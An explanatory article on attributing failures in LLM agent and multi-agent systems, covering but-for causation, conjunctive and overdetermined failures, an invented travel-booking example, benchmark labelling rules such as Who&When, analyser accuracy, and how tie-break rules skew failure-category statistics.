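# Attributing AI agent failures that have several simultaneous causes

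## How one agent failure can have several causes

Failure attribution means finding which part of an AI agent's run caused the run to fail. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. It repeatedly takes in an observation, reasons about it, chooses an action and carries it out through a tool such as a web browser, then feeds the result into the next round. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists reasoning, memory, planning and tool use as the four abilities that turn a language model into an agent. A multi-agent system divides one task among several agents with different roles. Magentic-One, which appears in much of the research on failures, has an orchestrator that plans and gives instructions, and four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and work in a terminal.

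A trajectory, sometimes called a trace, is the ordered record of one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four parts of each step: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory. An agent often fails without crashing: it finishes its work but gives a wrong answer, and the bad decision that led to it may have come dozens of steps earlier. A long trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to the failure.

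Reading such records by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts label 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours in total, or a little under half an hour per run. When an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the pages themselves to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Developers who rerun a large set of test tasks after every change cannot spend that time, so they hand the trajectories to another LLM, an automated analyser.

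### What an analyser returns

Analysers give three kinds of answer: a responsible step in the trajectory, a responsible agent or component of the system, and a failure category from a fixed list, such as "incorrect verification". Zhang and colleagues ask for the step and the agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later set of labelled failures, experts likewise marked the component primarily responsible and the step where the failure began.

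None of these answers can replace the others. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, assigned the category "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs and found that those failures began with five different kinds of fault, including wrong decisions, invented facts and misread observations. Someone who has only the category knows that a check went wrong, but not what it should have examined. The responsible component may also not be an agent. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness (the software that runs the agents) then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

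An analyser usually gives only one answer, whatever kind of answer it is. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) begins its instructions to the analyser by describing an expert at finding "the SINGLE critical step". Qi and colleagues observe that most attribution methods still assume one cause and one effect.

### The but-for test

The usual standard for calling something a cause comes from the law. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes this standard, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. Applied to agents, a fault, meaning one thing that went wrong in a run, is a cause of the failure if correcting that fault alone would have turned the failure into a success.

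Zhang and colleagues write this down formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace the action with a correct one, and call the resulting trajectory τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

Several mistakes in one run can meet this condition, in which case Zhang and colleagues keep the earliest.

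The test's result depends heavily on what "alone" means. The formal definition keeps the steps before t unchanged and has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". On a generous reading, the corrected run may also fix every later mistake, even those unrelated to step t, so the earliest mistake in almost any run would pass the test. The test can distinguish causes only if it corrects one fault, lets that fault's consequences change, and leaves every independent fault in place.

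### An invented example: the travel-booking system

The following system and its three runs are invented. A customer wants a return flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May and two nights in a hotel, for at most €600 in total. A research agent looks up prices and writes them into a shared note. A booking agent adds up the prices and books if the trip is within the limit; otherwise it asks for another flight. A checker reopens the airline's page before payment and sends the booking back if the price or the date is wrong. The hotel costs €200. The research agent first finds a flight at €420, which would bring the trip to €620. Another flight on the same day costs €310, so the task can be done for €510.

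In all three runs the research agent copies the €420 fare into the note as €240.

In the skipped-check run, the research agent copies the price incorrectly, the checker approves the booking without opening the airline's page, and the customer pays €620. If the research agent had copied the price correctly, the booking agent would have rejected the €620 flight and booked the one at €310, so the skipped check would have done no harm. If the price had still been wrong but the checker had opened the page, it would have found the real fare and sent the booking back. This is a conjunctive failure, meaning that it needed both faults and correcting either one would have prevented it.

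For the wrong-date run, the operator has switched off the checker. The price in the note is wrong as before, and the booking agent also enters 21 May instead of 12 May, though fares are the same on both days. Correcting only the price gets the customer an affordable trip on the wrong day, while correcting only the date gets them the right day at €620. The task succeeds only if both faults are corrected. This failure is overdetermined because each fault was enough on its own to cause it.

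The checker is also off in the wrong-total run, but the date is right. The booking agent adds €240 and €200, gets €440, and books. The trajectory contains two wrong numbers, but the total is wrong only because the price is wrong, which makes this an error chain. Correcting the price also corrects the total and prevents the failure. The effect of correcting only the total depends on how the booking agent uses it. If the agent compares the total with the €600 limit, the correct total of €620 stops the booking. If it instead compares the noted fare with a flight allowance of €400 and calculates the total only for the receipt, the customer gets an accurate receipt for a trip that is still too expensive.

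| Run | Structure | Correct only the price | Correct only the other fault | Which faults pass the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, skipped check | Conjunctive | Success | Success | Both |
| Wrong price, wrong date | Overdetermined | Failure | Failure | Neither |
| Wrong price, wrong total | Error chain | Success | Success or failure, depending on how the booking agent uses the total | The price always, the total sometimes |

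An analyser that must name one decisive fault therefore has two right answers in the skipped-check run and none in the wrong-date run. The wrong-date run is more awkward, because a developer who tests each correction separately would see the run fail both times and might conclude that neither fault caused the failure.

The table also shows that the test cannot distinguish the wrong-total run from the skipped-check run when the wrong total passes, because both runs show two decisive faults. To tell them apart, one has to correct the price and check whether the other fault remains. The correction removes the wrong total but not the skipped check.

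Researchers who build analysers generally want to find the error that started a chain, not the later errors it caused. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) scores each error by estimating whether correcting it alone would avoid or greatly reduce the failure, and lowers the score of a symptom whose upstream cause is still in place. For runs that several repairs seem able to rescue, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ranks the step that introduced an error above the steps that merely carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. This is sensible for the wrong total, since correcting only the total would leave a false fare in the note for the next agent to use. It does not help with the skipped-check run, where neither fault introduced the other.

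One complication from the philosophy of causation is that what counts as a cause can depend on which faults are listed as candidates. If the operator had left a working checker on in the wrong-date run, it would have caught both the price and the date. So if "no checker" is on the list of faults, it passes the but-for test, although no other fault in that run does. Halpern accounts for this dependence by defining causes only relative to a model, which includes a chosen set of variables. An analyser's list of possible faults is such a choice, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

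Timing is the other complication. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would call Suzy's throw the cause, but it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have shattered without it. The wrong-date run would be similar if the customer's bank had refused the €620 payment and ended the run before the date could matter. The price would then explain what happened and the date would not, but both faults would still need correcting for the next run to succeed.

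### Two opposite uses of "AND"

Halpern's forest fire is the standard example of the conjunctive and overdetermined structures. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. In the conjunctive version, the fire needs both, so each passes the but-for test. In the overdetermined version, either is enough, so neither passes. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) analyzes both cases and gets the same result.

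The trouble starts when authors attach the words "AND" and "OR" to these cases, because the words change places when one turns from faults to repairs. In logical notation, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

- Skipped-check run: failure = wrong price ∧ skipped check, so success = ¬wrong price ∨ ¬skipped check.
- Wrong-date run: failure = wrong price ∨ wrong date, so success = ¬wrong price ∧ ¬wrong date.

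"AND" can mean that a failure needed both faults, as in the skipped-check run, or that preventing it takes both repairs, as in the wrong-date run. *What caused what?* (2017), on the theory of causation, uses the first meaning when it maps a fire that needs both lightning and a match to an AND gate. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, with "Joint-AND" for agent failures in which two messages must both be repaired and "Alternative-OR" for those in which either repair is enough. Its Joint-AND failures are therefore overdetermined, and its Alternative-OR failures are conjunctive.

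Halpern's own definition adds to the confusion. When either lightning or a match would have been enough to start the fire, it makes the combination of the two the cause. When the fire needed both, it treats them as two separate causes. *What caused what?* describes this as "arguably reversing the logical structures of the examples". The definition combines them in the first case because both would have to change for the outcome to change.

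A failure is conjunctive if it needed all of the faults to occur, so correcting any one of them rescues the run. It is overdetermined if each fault was enough to cause it alone, in which case the run succeeds only if every fault is corrected.

### Several causes in real runs

Wang and colleagues roughly estimated how often a failure has more than one cause. They had an LLM read 95 failed runs, nearly all from the collection of Zhang and colleagues, and record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, along with any second, causally independent fault that also reached it. The LLM recorded a second fault in 26 runs. In 8 more, the second event was a harness fault of the content-filter kind, which brings the total to 34 runs, or 36%. No human had yet checked a sample of these records. The researchers also did not rerun any agents, so the figure does not separate conjunctive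 failures from overdetermined ones. It is better evidence that multiple causes are common than of how common they are.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Magentic-One run in which the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a control that did not exist. The web agent clicked on an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues consider it inappropriate to blame either agent alone. The same run also contained four separate attempts at the task, each with a new plan and different possible points of error. Such retries tend to make failures conjunctive, meaning that the run fails only if every attempt fails, so repairing any one attempt may be enough. That fits what Ma and colleagues found when they edited failed runs and restarted them: several distinct changes could each rescue the same task.

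When several causes act together in a run, the failure has several causes even if every analyst lists the same ones. This differs from disagreement between analysts, who may read the same run differently. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for such disagreement by accepting several plausible attributions of one failure. Having several causes also differs from uncertainty about a single cause, where one fault made the difference but the evidence does not yet show which.

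## How benchmarks reduce a failure to one decisive step

Researchers test an analyser by comparing its answers with an answer key, a set of failed runs in which experts have marked the responsible agent and step. The key needs one entry for every run, so when two faults pass the but-for test, or none does, the experts need another rule to choose a step. An analyser gets credit only if its choice matches theirs.

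### The earliest decisive error

Much of the research uses the key that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025 for their 184 failed runs, under the name Who&When. Its rule starts from the decisive errors defined above. Let C(τ) be the set of all pairs (i, t) for which correcting agent i's action at step t rescues the failed run τ, that is, Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0. The label is the pair in this set with the smallest t:

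(i*, t*) = arg min t, over all (i, t) in C(τ).

Agent i* is the "who" and step t* is the "when".

The but-for test identifies the causes, but it doesn't rank earlier causes above later ones, so choosing the earliest step is a tie-break rule. Later work acknowledges this. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a run can contain several decisive errors, and then define the root cause as the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* does the same to follow the Who&When labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain the extra decisive errors by error propagation, but that covers only cases where one error leads to another. In the skipped-check run of the travel-booking example, both faults are decisive and neither produced the other.

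*Error-Propagation Modeling* also defines the correction more strictly. It lets the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step, which rules out the generous reading of the original definition. Under this stricter definition, C(τ) can be empty, in which case there is no earliest decisive error.

### The Who&When benchmark

Of the 184 runs, 58 come from Magentic-One and 126 from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two test sets that require web research and tool use. The experts agreed on the labels over several rounds. They judged from the record what a correction would have done and did not rerun the agents to check.

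The record limits how good those judgements can be. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full prompt and context it was responding to. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that a developer cannot reliably attribute the failure from such a record in at least 21% of the 184 runs. Each of these runs may have only one cause, but the evidence does not show which one, and the answer key still gives a single definite step for each.

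Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of prompting an LLM to find the labelled step:

- All-at-once puts the whole trajectory into one prompt and asks for the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step reveals the trajectory one step at a time, asks whether the latest step contains the mistake, and stops at the first yes.
- Binary search asks which half of the trajectory contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half until one step is left.

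The step-by-step method is weak because the LLM must judge each step before seeing whether a later one corrected the mistake, even though the method seems a natural match for an earliest-error rule. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that step-by-step also needs 16 times as many LLM calls as all-at-once on Magentic-One runs.

Benchmarks usually report two scores. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the analyser names the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* quotes the early all-at-once results with GPT-4o as 51.1% to 54.3% for the agent and 12.5% to 13.5% for the step. In a later comparison in *Error-Propagation Modeling*, all three prompts did worse than random choice at naming the step in the CaptainAgent runs, scoring between 15.9% and 17.8% against 19.1% for random choice.

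### Accuracy in late 2026

Scores have risen a long way since then. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Analyser | Magentic-One runs: agent | Magentic-One runs: step | CaptainAgent runs: agent | CaptainAgent runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| CHIEF, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues (February) | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling* (October) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
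| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (October) | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (October) | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly (October) | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The best analysers now name the labelled agent in roughly four out of five runs. They find the exact step in about half of the short CaptainAgent runs and fewer than two in five of the longer Magentic-One runs.

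Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are all multiples of 1/28 or 1/63, so they seem to have tested on about half of each group. At that size, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on the Magentic-One steps by a single run. Test conditions also vary. The table gives CHIEF's scores as its developers reported them, but *Error-Propagation Modeling* lists it at only 68.8% and 45.6% on the CaptainAgent runs, in a comparison where no method sees the correct answer to the task.

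Results on other test data are similar for short runs and much worse for long ones. *BLADE* (2026) averages 66.8% for the agent and 57.6% for the step over five groups of natural and deliberately injected failures, though plain all-at-once prompting reaches 52.0% for the step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which filters out unlikely steps before another analyser chooses, reports 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. Its best method found the labelled step in 24.1% of them and the responsible role in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always guessing the most common role for each type of task. Five older methods, all using the same model, scored 30.4% to 36.4% for the step on Who&When but only 2.8% to 13.2% on these runs. The tasks also differ, so length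 may not explain the whole drop.

Long runs are hard partly because the analyser misses evidence. The CaptainAgent runs don't have this problem, because their median length is just 2,400 tokens and a modern LLM can read one in full. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attribute these failures and then asked it three more times to look for evidence it had not examined. Its score fell from 0.516 to 0.437. The model had almost nothing left to read, so the further requests mostly pressed it to abandon its answer.

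Some of the remaining errors may be answers that name a real cause. If the skipped-check run were in Who&When, an analyser that named the skipped check would score zero, even though correcting that fault would rescue the run. A step accuracy of 50% therefore does not mean that the other half of the answers name irrelevant steps. Several benchmarks give credit for steps near the labelled one, but this does not solve the problem, because a nearby step can be unrelated to the failure and another real cause may be thirty steps away.

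The same doubt applies to an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the labelled step. With Qwen 7B, a small open model, a probe found the step in 47.6% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. They conclude that the model has the information but doesn't express it. That may be right, but a probe trained on the labels can also learn the annotators' habits. For instance, in both Who&When and the data of *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the labelled steps in Magentic-One runs cluster near the start.

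### Two other rules for choosing the step

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces a benchmark of 220 failed runs, TraceElephant, with a different rule. It labels the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails.

Taken literally, this would put most labels near the end of the run, since an LLM might notice an old mistake at almost any moment. The annotators therefore consider each component's role. If a later component has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that component fails to catch it. For example, if one agent invents a fact at step t and a verifier meant to detect such inventions lets it through at step t + 2, the label goes to the verifier. With GPT-4o as the analyser and the correct answer available, the best average accuracy on this benchmark is 66.7% for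 the agent and 33.3% for the step. These scores are not directly comparable with those on Who&When, because the two benchmarks use different criteria for their labels.

Barke and colleagues look for the "first unrecoverable failure". Their annotators mark every failure in a run, including those the agents later overcome, and then work backwards from the end to find the earliest one from which the agents never recover. This matters most in long runs with many errors. The 44 Magentic-One runs in their benchmark contain 295 marked failures, an average of 6.7 per run.

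All 44 runs come from Who&When, and the two keys give the same step in only 16 of them. Some of the other 28 differences may come from people reading the runs differently, but at least one comes from the rule for choosing the step. In that run, the Who&When label is step 3, where the web agent could not open the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues treat this label as a misdiagnosis. They point out that the orchestrator got around the problem by switching to the agent that reads files, and that the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. The error at step 3 may still be a cause under the but-for test, even though the orchestrator overcame it. If the web agent had opened the documents, the orchestrator would have had no reason to switch, and the invented path might never have come up.

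Newer methods partly adopt this view. CHIEF assigns no responsibility to an error that a later step corrects. Zhang, Feng and colleagues label the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. If one agent faithfully carries out another's faulty instruction, they label the instruction.

### The rules applied to the travel-booking runs

The table applies each rule to the three invented runs, which all begin with the wrongly copied fare. Only the skipped-check run has its checker switched on. The last column follows the backward search of Barke and colleagues.

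| Run | Earliest decisive error | Step where failure becomes inevitable | Earliest failure never recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, skipped check | Research agent (price) | Checker (skipped check) | Research agent (price) |
| Wrong price, wrong date | No answer | Research agent (price) | Research agent (price) |
| Wrong price, wrong total | Research agent (price) | Research agent (price) | Research agent (price) |

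The two rules select different culprits in the skipped-check run, although nobody disputes what happened in it. Both faults are in C(τ). The earliest-error rule selects the price error and discards the skipped check, which is just as real a cause. The inevitability rule discards the price error instead, because the booking could still have been saved until the checker approved it. A checker always acts after the work it checks, so whenever a mistake and a missed check combine to cause a failure, the earliest-error rule selects the agent that made the mistake and the inevitability rule selects the checker. Under the first rule, a team would conclude that its research agent is unreliable, and under the second, that its checker is.

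Either correction would have rescued this run, but the choice between them affects later runs. If the developer improves only the copying of prices, the checker will still approve bookings without inspecting them, so it will miss a wrong date just as it missed the wrong price.

In the wrong-date run, neither correction works alone, so C(τ) is empty and the earliest-error rule can't select a step. An annotator who must still give a label has to stretch the definition, for example by assuming that correcting the price also repairs the date. The other two rules select the step where the research agent writes down the false fare, because with the checker off, no component is assigned to catch it and failure is already inevitable. But this answer leaves out the wrong date, which would make the run fail even if the fare were corrected.

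The instructions that Barke and colleagues give their LLM judge have the same problem. The judge must pick the first step whose faults are "sufficient to explain why the run fails", which they take to mean that correcting the step would plausibly change the outcome. In an error chain, correcting a fault that is sufficient for failure usually does change the outcome. But in the wrong-date run, the wrong price is enough to make the run fail, and correcting it would not change the outcome. In the skipped-check run, correcting either fault would change the outcome, though neither would have caused the failure alone.

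One way to avoid such cases is to create the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) does this for 12,326 runs drawn from 26 benchmarks. Its pipeline exactly replays the successful opening steps of a run, then injects a failure, so the label is known in advance. This makes the labels much more certain and produces them at a scale that human annotators could not match. It also narrows what the benchmark can test. If the run would have succeeded without the injected fault, that fault passes the but-for test by design, so the benchmark excludes failures like the wrong-date run, where no fault passes. Conjunctive failures can still occur, since a later agent may miss a chance to catch the injected fault, but the benchmark attributes the failure to the injection. The runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps.

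### The case for naming the earliest error

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that one failure can allow several plausible attributions. Even so, the earliest-error rule has practical advantages. It gives every analyser the same target, a step number that is either right or wrong, so researchers can compare dozens of methods without arguing over each answer. A developer can also check a named step by correcting it and rerunning the agent from there. A list of every error, which might have seven entries for a Magentic-One run, gives the developer no such starting point.

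There is some evidence that naming a single step helps with repairs. *AgenTracer* trains a small model to find the decisive error, using runs labelled through replay and injected faults. Feeding the model's diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. This does not show that naming the earliest cause helps more than naming another cause in the same run.

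The earliest-error rule works best in a true error chain such as the wrong-total run, where it identifies the false fare rather than the total computed from it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe a real run of the same kind, in which an agent planning a trip mistook nightly lodging prices for the total for two nights. Later checks did not change the figure, and neither did a correction to the food and activities budget. An analyser might have blamed any of the many plans and checks that repeated the mistake. The rule leads back to step 73, where the agent first recorded the nightly price as the price of the whole stay.

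## How classifiers choose one failure category when several apply

To find out which kinds of error are most common across hundreds of failed runs, a team uses a category classifier, a model or script that assigns each run one category from a fixed list. The result is a table of percentages, such as 40% skipped verification and 25% wrong tool. When a run fits several categories, a tie-break rule decides which one is counted.

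### From a trajectory to a percentage

The classifier starts with a record of the failure and a definition of each category. *DiagEval* (2026), which tests software using agents that operate its graphical interface, gives a model the reason an agent failed and requires it to choose exactly one of five categories: insufficient exploration, wrong strategy, wrong target, environment boundary or "unknown". The prompt illustrates the categories with concrete examples.

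The classifier first looks through the record of a failed run τ for evidence of each category. Let E(τ) be the set of categories for which it finds evidence. If E(τ) has one member, the classifier assigns that category. If E(τ) is empty, the run goes to a residual category such as "unknown" or "other". If E(τ) has several members, the tie-break rule keeps one and drops the rest, and the final percentages don't show which ones it dropped.

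Some classifiers record the evidence for each category separately, so a developer can inspect E(τ) afterwards. If the prompt requests only one category, the model looks for evidence and chooses a category in a single call. Unless the prompt includes a tie-break rule, the developer doesn't know which rule the model follows when several categories apply, or whether it follows the same one every time.

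A single cause can put two categories in E(τ). In the travel-booking example, the research agent made one mistake, but its false fare would fit both "misread tool output" and "wrong value in memory" if a list had both categories. Some lists overlap by design. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes its seven categories as separate dimensions of an agent's behaviour and does not treat them as mutually exclusive. Other lists overlap because they mix mistakes with their consequences. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, avoid some of these overlaps by adding two fields to the main category, one for the kind of mistake (such as a wrong argument) and one for its impact (such as a privacy leak). If a wrong argument leaks private data, the classifier can record both without having to choose between them.

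### Tie-break rules in use

The simplest rule is to test the categories in a fixed order and stop at the first match. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The paper sorts failures into ten categories, including calls to unknown interfaces, missing items and wrong answers, and warns that "an earlier cause can mask a later one". Here "earlier" refers to the order of the tests, which may differ from the order of events in the run. If the test for interface errors comes before the test for missing items, a run that wasted a few turns on an unknown interface and later left out half the items counts as an interface error.

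The same paper counts failures differently in its two other environments. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, one run can receive several labels. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the paper assigns each failed run to the first milestone the agent never reached: finding the object, picking it up, cleaning or heating it, or putting it in the right place. One figure shows all three sets of results as percentages of the tasks in each environment. A 20% share in ScienceWorld means a fifth of the runs showed the problem, whereas in AppWorld it means a fifth showed the problem and matched no earlier test.

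A fixed priority list has the same effect as ordered tests, because the classifier chooses the highest-ranked category that applies. This category is the earliest cause only when the errors occurred in the same order as the list. If planning ranks above retrieval, the classifier would record a planning failure even when the agent planned badly because a search had returned an outdated document.

Other rules follow the order of events in each run. *Aegis* (2025) classifies 142 failed runs by the first subtask that did not succeed, ignoring slips that the agent corrected without harm to the result. *SWE-PolyVision* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version for agents that repair software using several screenshots. It divides the work into six stages: observing the images, aligning them, integrating what they show, proposing a cause, verifying it and making the repair.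 The primary category is the first stage for which the trajectory contains no supporting evidence, and secondary labels can record later consequences. Wu and colleagues have not yet applied this rule, so it has produced no failure frequencies. The rule could also treat an unrecorded step as a failed one. An agent that compared two screenshots correctly without writing the comparison down would get an alignment failure, even if its only mistake was in the final patch.

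In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) choose the primary category by which cause they would fix, instead of by order. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 failed AppWorld runs, give each one or more of seven labels, and mark as primary the label that best answers "if you could only fix one root cause". Their instructions allow a second label when it describes a causally distinct error, or when the task would still fail with only one of the errors removed.

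That second condition describes an overdetermined failure such as the wrong-date run, which should therefore get both labels. But the question that selects the primary label has no good answer for that run, because no single fix would have prevented the failure. For the skipped-check run it has two good answers, because either of two fixes would have. The question has a clear answer mainly for runs with one cause, or one cause and its consequences, where there is little to decide.

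The model could assign several labels, but the shares that Jiang and colleagues publish count only the primary one. In 11 of the 30 AppWorld runs the agent never obtained the information it needed, in 10 it had the information but overlooked it, and in the other 9 it failed for different reasons. A different primary label in one run could have reversed the order of the first two groups. The model was also told that a single label captures most failures well and that it should be conservative about adding others, so even the full label sets may understate how often categories overlap.

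### Beesetty's ordering test

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how much a tie-break rule matters, though it studies mathematics problems rather than agent runs. The study began as a comparison of how language models fail. Twelve models attempted school-level word problems in eleven languages, and the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, inspected each solution. Removing records in which the pipeline itself had broken down left 2,316 graded solutions, of which 1,546 were failures.

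The study uses four categories:

- Compositional Collapse: the model notices a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes halfway through, and later drops or misapplies it.
- Reasoning Drift: the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest of the solution.
- Format Instability: the output breaks a required structure.
- Mismodeling: the residual category, for failures with no evidence of the other three.

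For each of the first three categories, the judge either quoted evidence from the solution or wrote "none". A script then checked the categories in order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common category for all twelve models.

However, 775 of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of these the categories were Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty tested Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. The table shows five of the models.

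| Model | Failures | Top category, Collapse tested first | Top category, Drift tested first | Failures with evidence for several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12b | 175 | Collapse, 78.3% | Drift, 74.3% | 57.1% |
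| Neural-Chat-7b | 184 | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% | 72.3% |

The exception, Claude Sonnet 5, was also the judge. Its solutions may have been easier to classify, or it may have resolved ambiguities in its own work more neatly, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The residual category contains only runs that match no other category, so its position in the order makes no difference. The other three categories can be ordered in six ways. Across those six orders, Collapse's share of all failures ranges from 26.4% to 76.4%, and Drift's ranges from 14.9% to 64.7%. Each is the most common category in three of the six.

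The size of these ranges follows from the way ordered tests work. A category tested first receives every failure with any evidence for it. A category tested last receives only the failures with evidence for nothing else. For a category c,

highest share − lowest share = share of failures in which c appears in E(τ) together with another category.

For Collapse, the range is 76.4% − 26.4% = 50.0%. A team that has stored E(τ) for each run can therefore calculate the range for every category without trying any other order. The highest share is also useful by itself because it counts every failure with evidence for the category, regardless of the order. Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported its highest share, which varies from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models.

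Weak models increase the overlap between categories, but it also occurs in stronger models. Four of the twelve models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and accounted for 740 of the failures. Among the other eight models, 38.7% of failures had evidence for several categories.

Half of the failures fit two categories, but fewer than half may have had two causes, because one event can meet the definitions of both Collapse and Drift. For example, a model that starts correctly and then drops a required quantity has abandoned part of the problem and also made a late error that spreads. Many of the 761 shared cases may be single mistakes like this. The percentages depend on the order just as much either way, but the remedy differs. Better definitions could stop a single mistake from fitting both categories, but would still leave two categories where the model made two separate mistakes.

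### Disagreement over the evidence

The ordering test reuses the judge's evidence without checking it and changes only how a category is chosen from it. Beesetty also checked the evidence by asking people whether they saw Collapse in the same solutions.

Native speakers of the eleven languages read 179 solutions. For each, they said whether the answer was correct and, if it was wrong, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They saw neither the name of the category nor the judge's verdict. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

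κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater gave the same number of "yes" answers but distributed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The speakers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. Of the 142 solutions that the speakers considered wrong, they agreed on whether Collapse was present in 72, or 50.7%. The judge found Collapse in 66.2% of those 142 solutions and the speakers in 36.6%, so chance would produce 45.7% agreement. Kappa for Collapse is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

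One possible explanation was that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently. To test this, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 solutions without seeing the first ratings. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the remaining 121, the two groups agreed at a kappa of 0.659, so people could apply the category fairly consistently.

The model might also have been incapable of the task, so Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the human reviewers' exact instructions and had it judge the same 142 solutions again. The model gave a definite answer for 106 of the 121 solutions that both groups of people could decide.

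| Comparison | Question | Solutions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speakers and judge, original prompt | Is the answer correct? | 178 | 0.932 |
| First speakers and judge, original prompt | Is it Collapse? | 142 | 0.093 |
| First and second speakers | Is it Collapse? | 121 | 0.659 |
| Second speakers and judge, original prompt | Is it Collapse? | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second speakers and judge, human instructions | Is it Collapse? | 106 | 0.636 |

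The last two rows use the same model, people and solutions, and only the instructions differ. With the human instructions, the model agrees with the second group about as well as the first group does, so Beesetty blames the original prompt rather than the model or the category. The model's answers under the two prompts also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.197.

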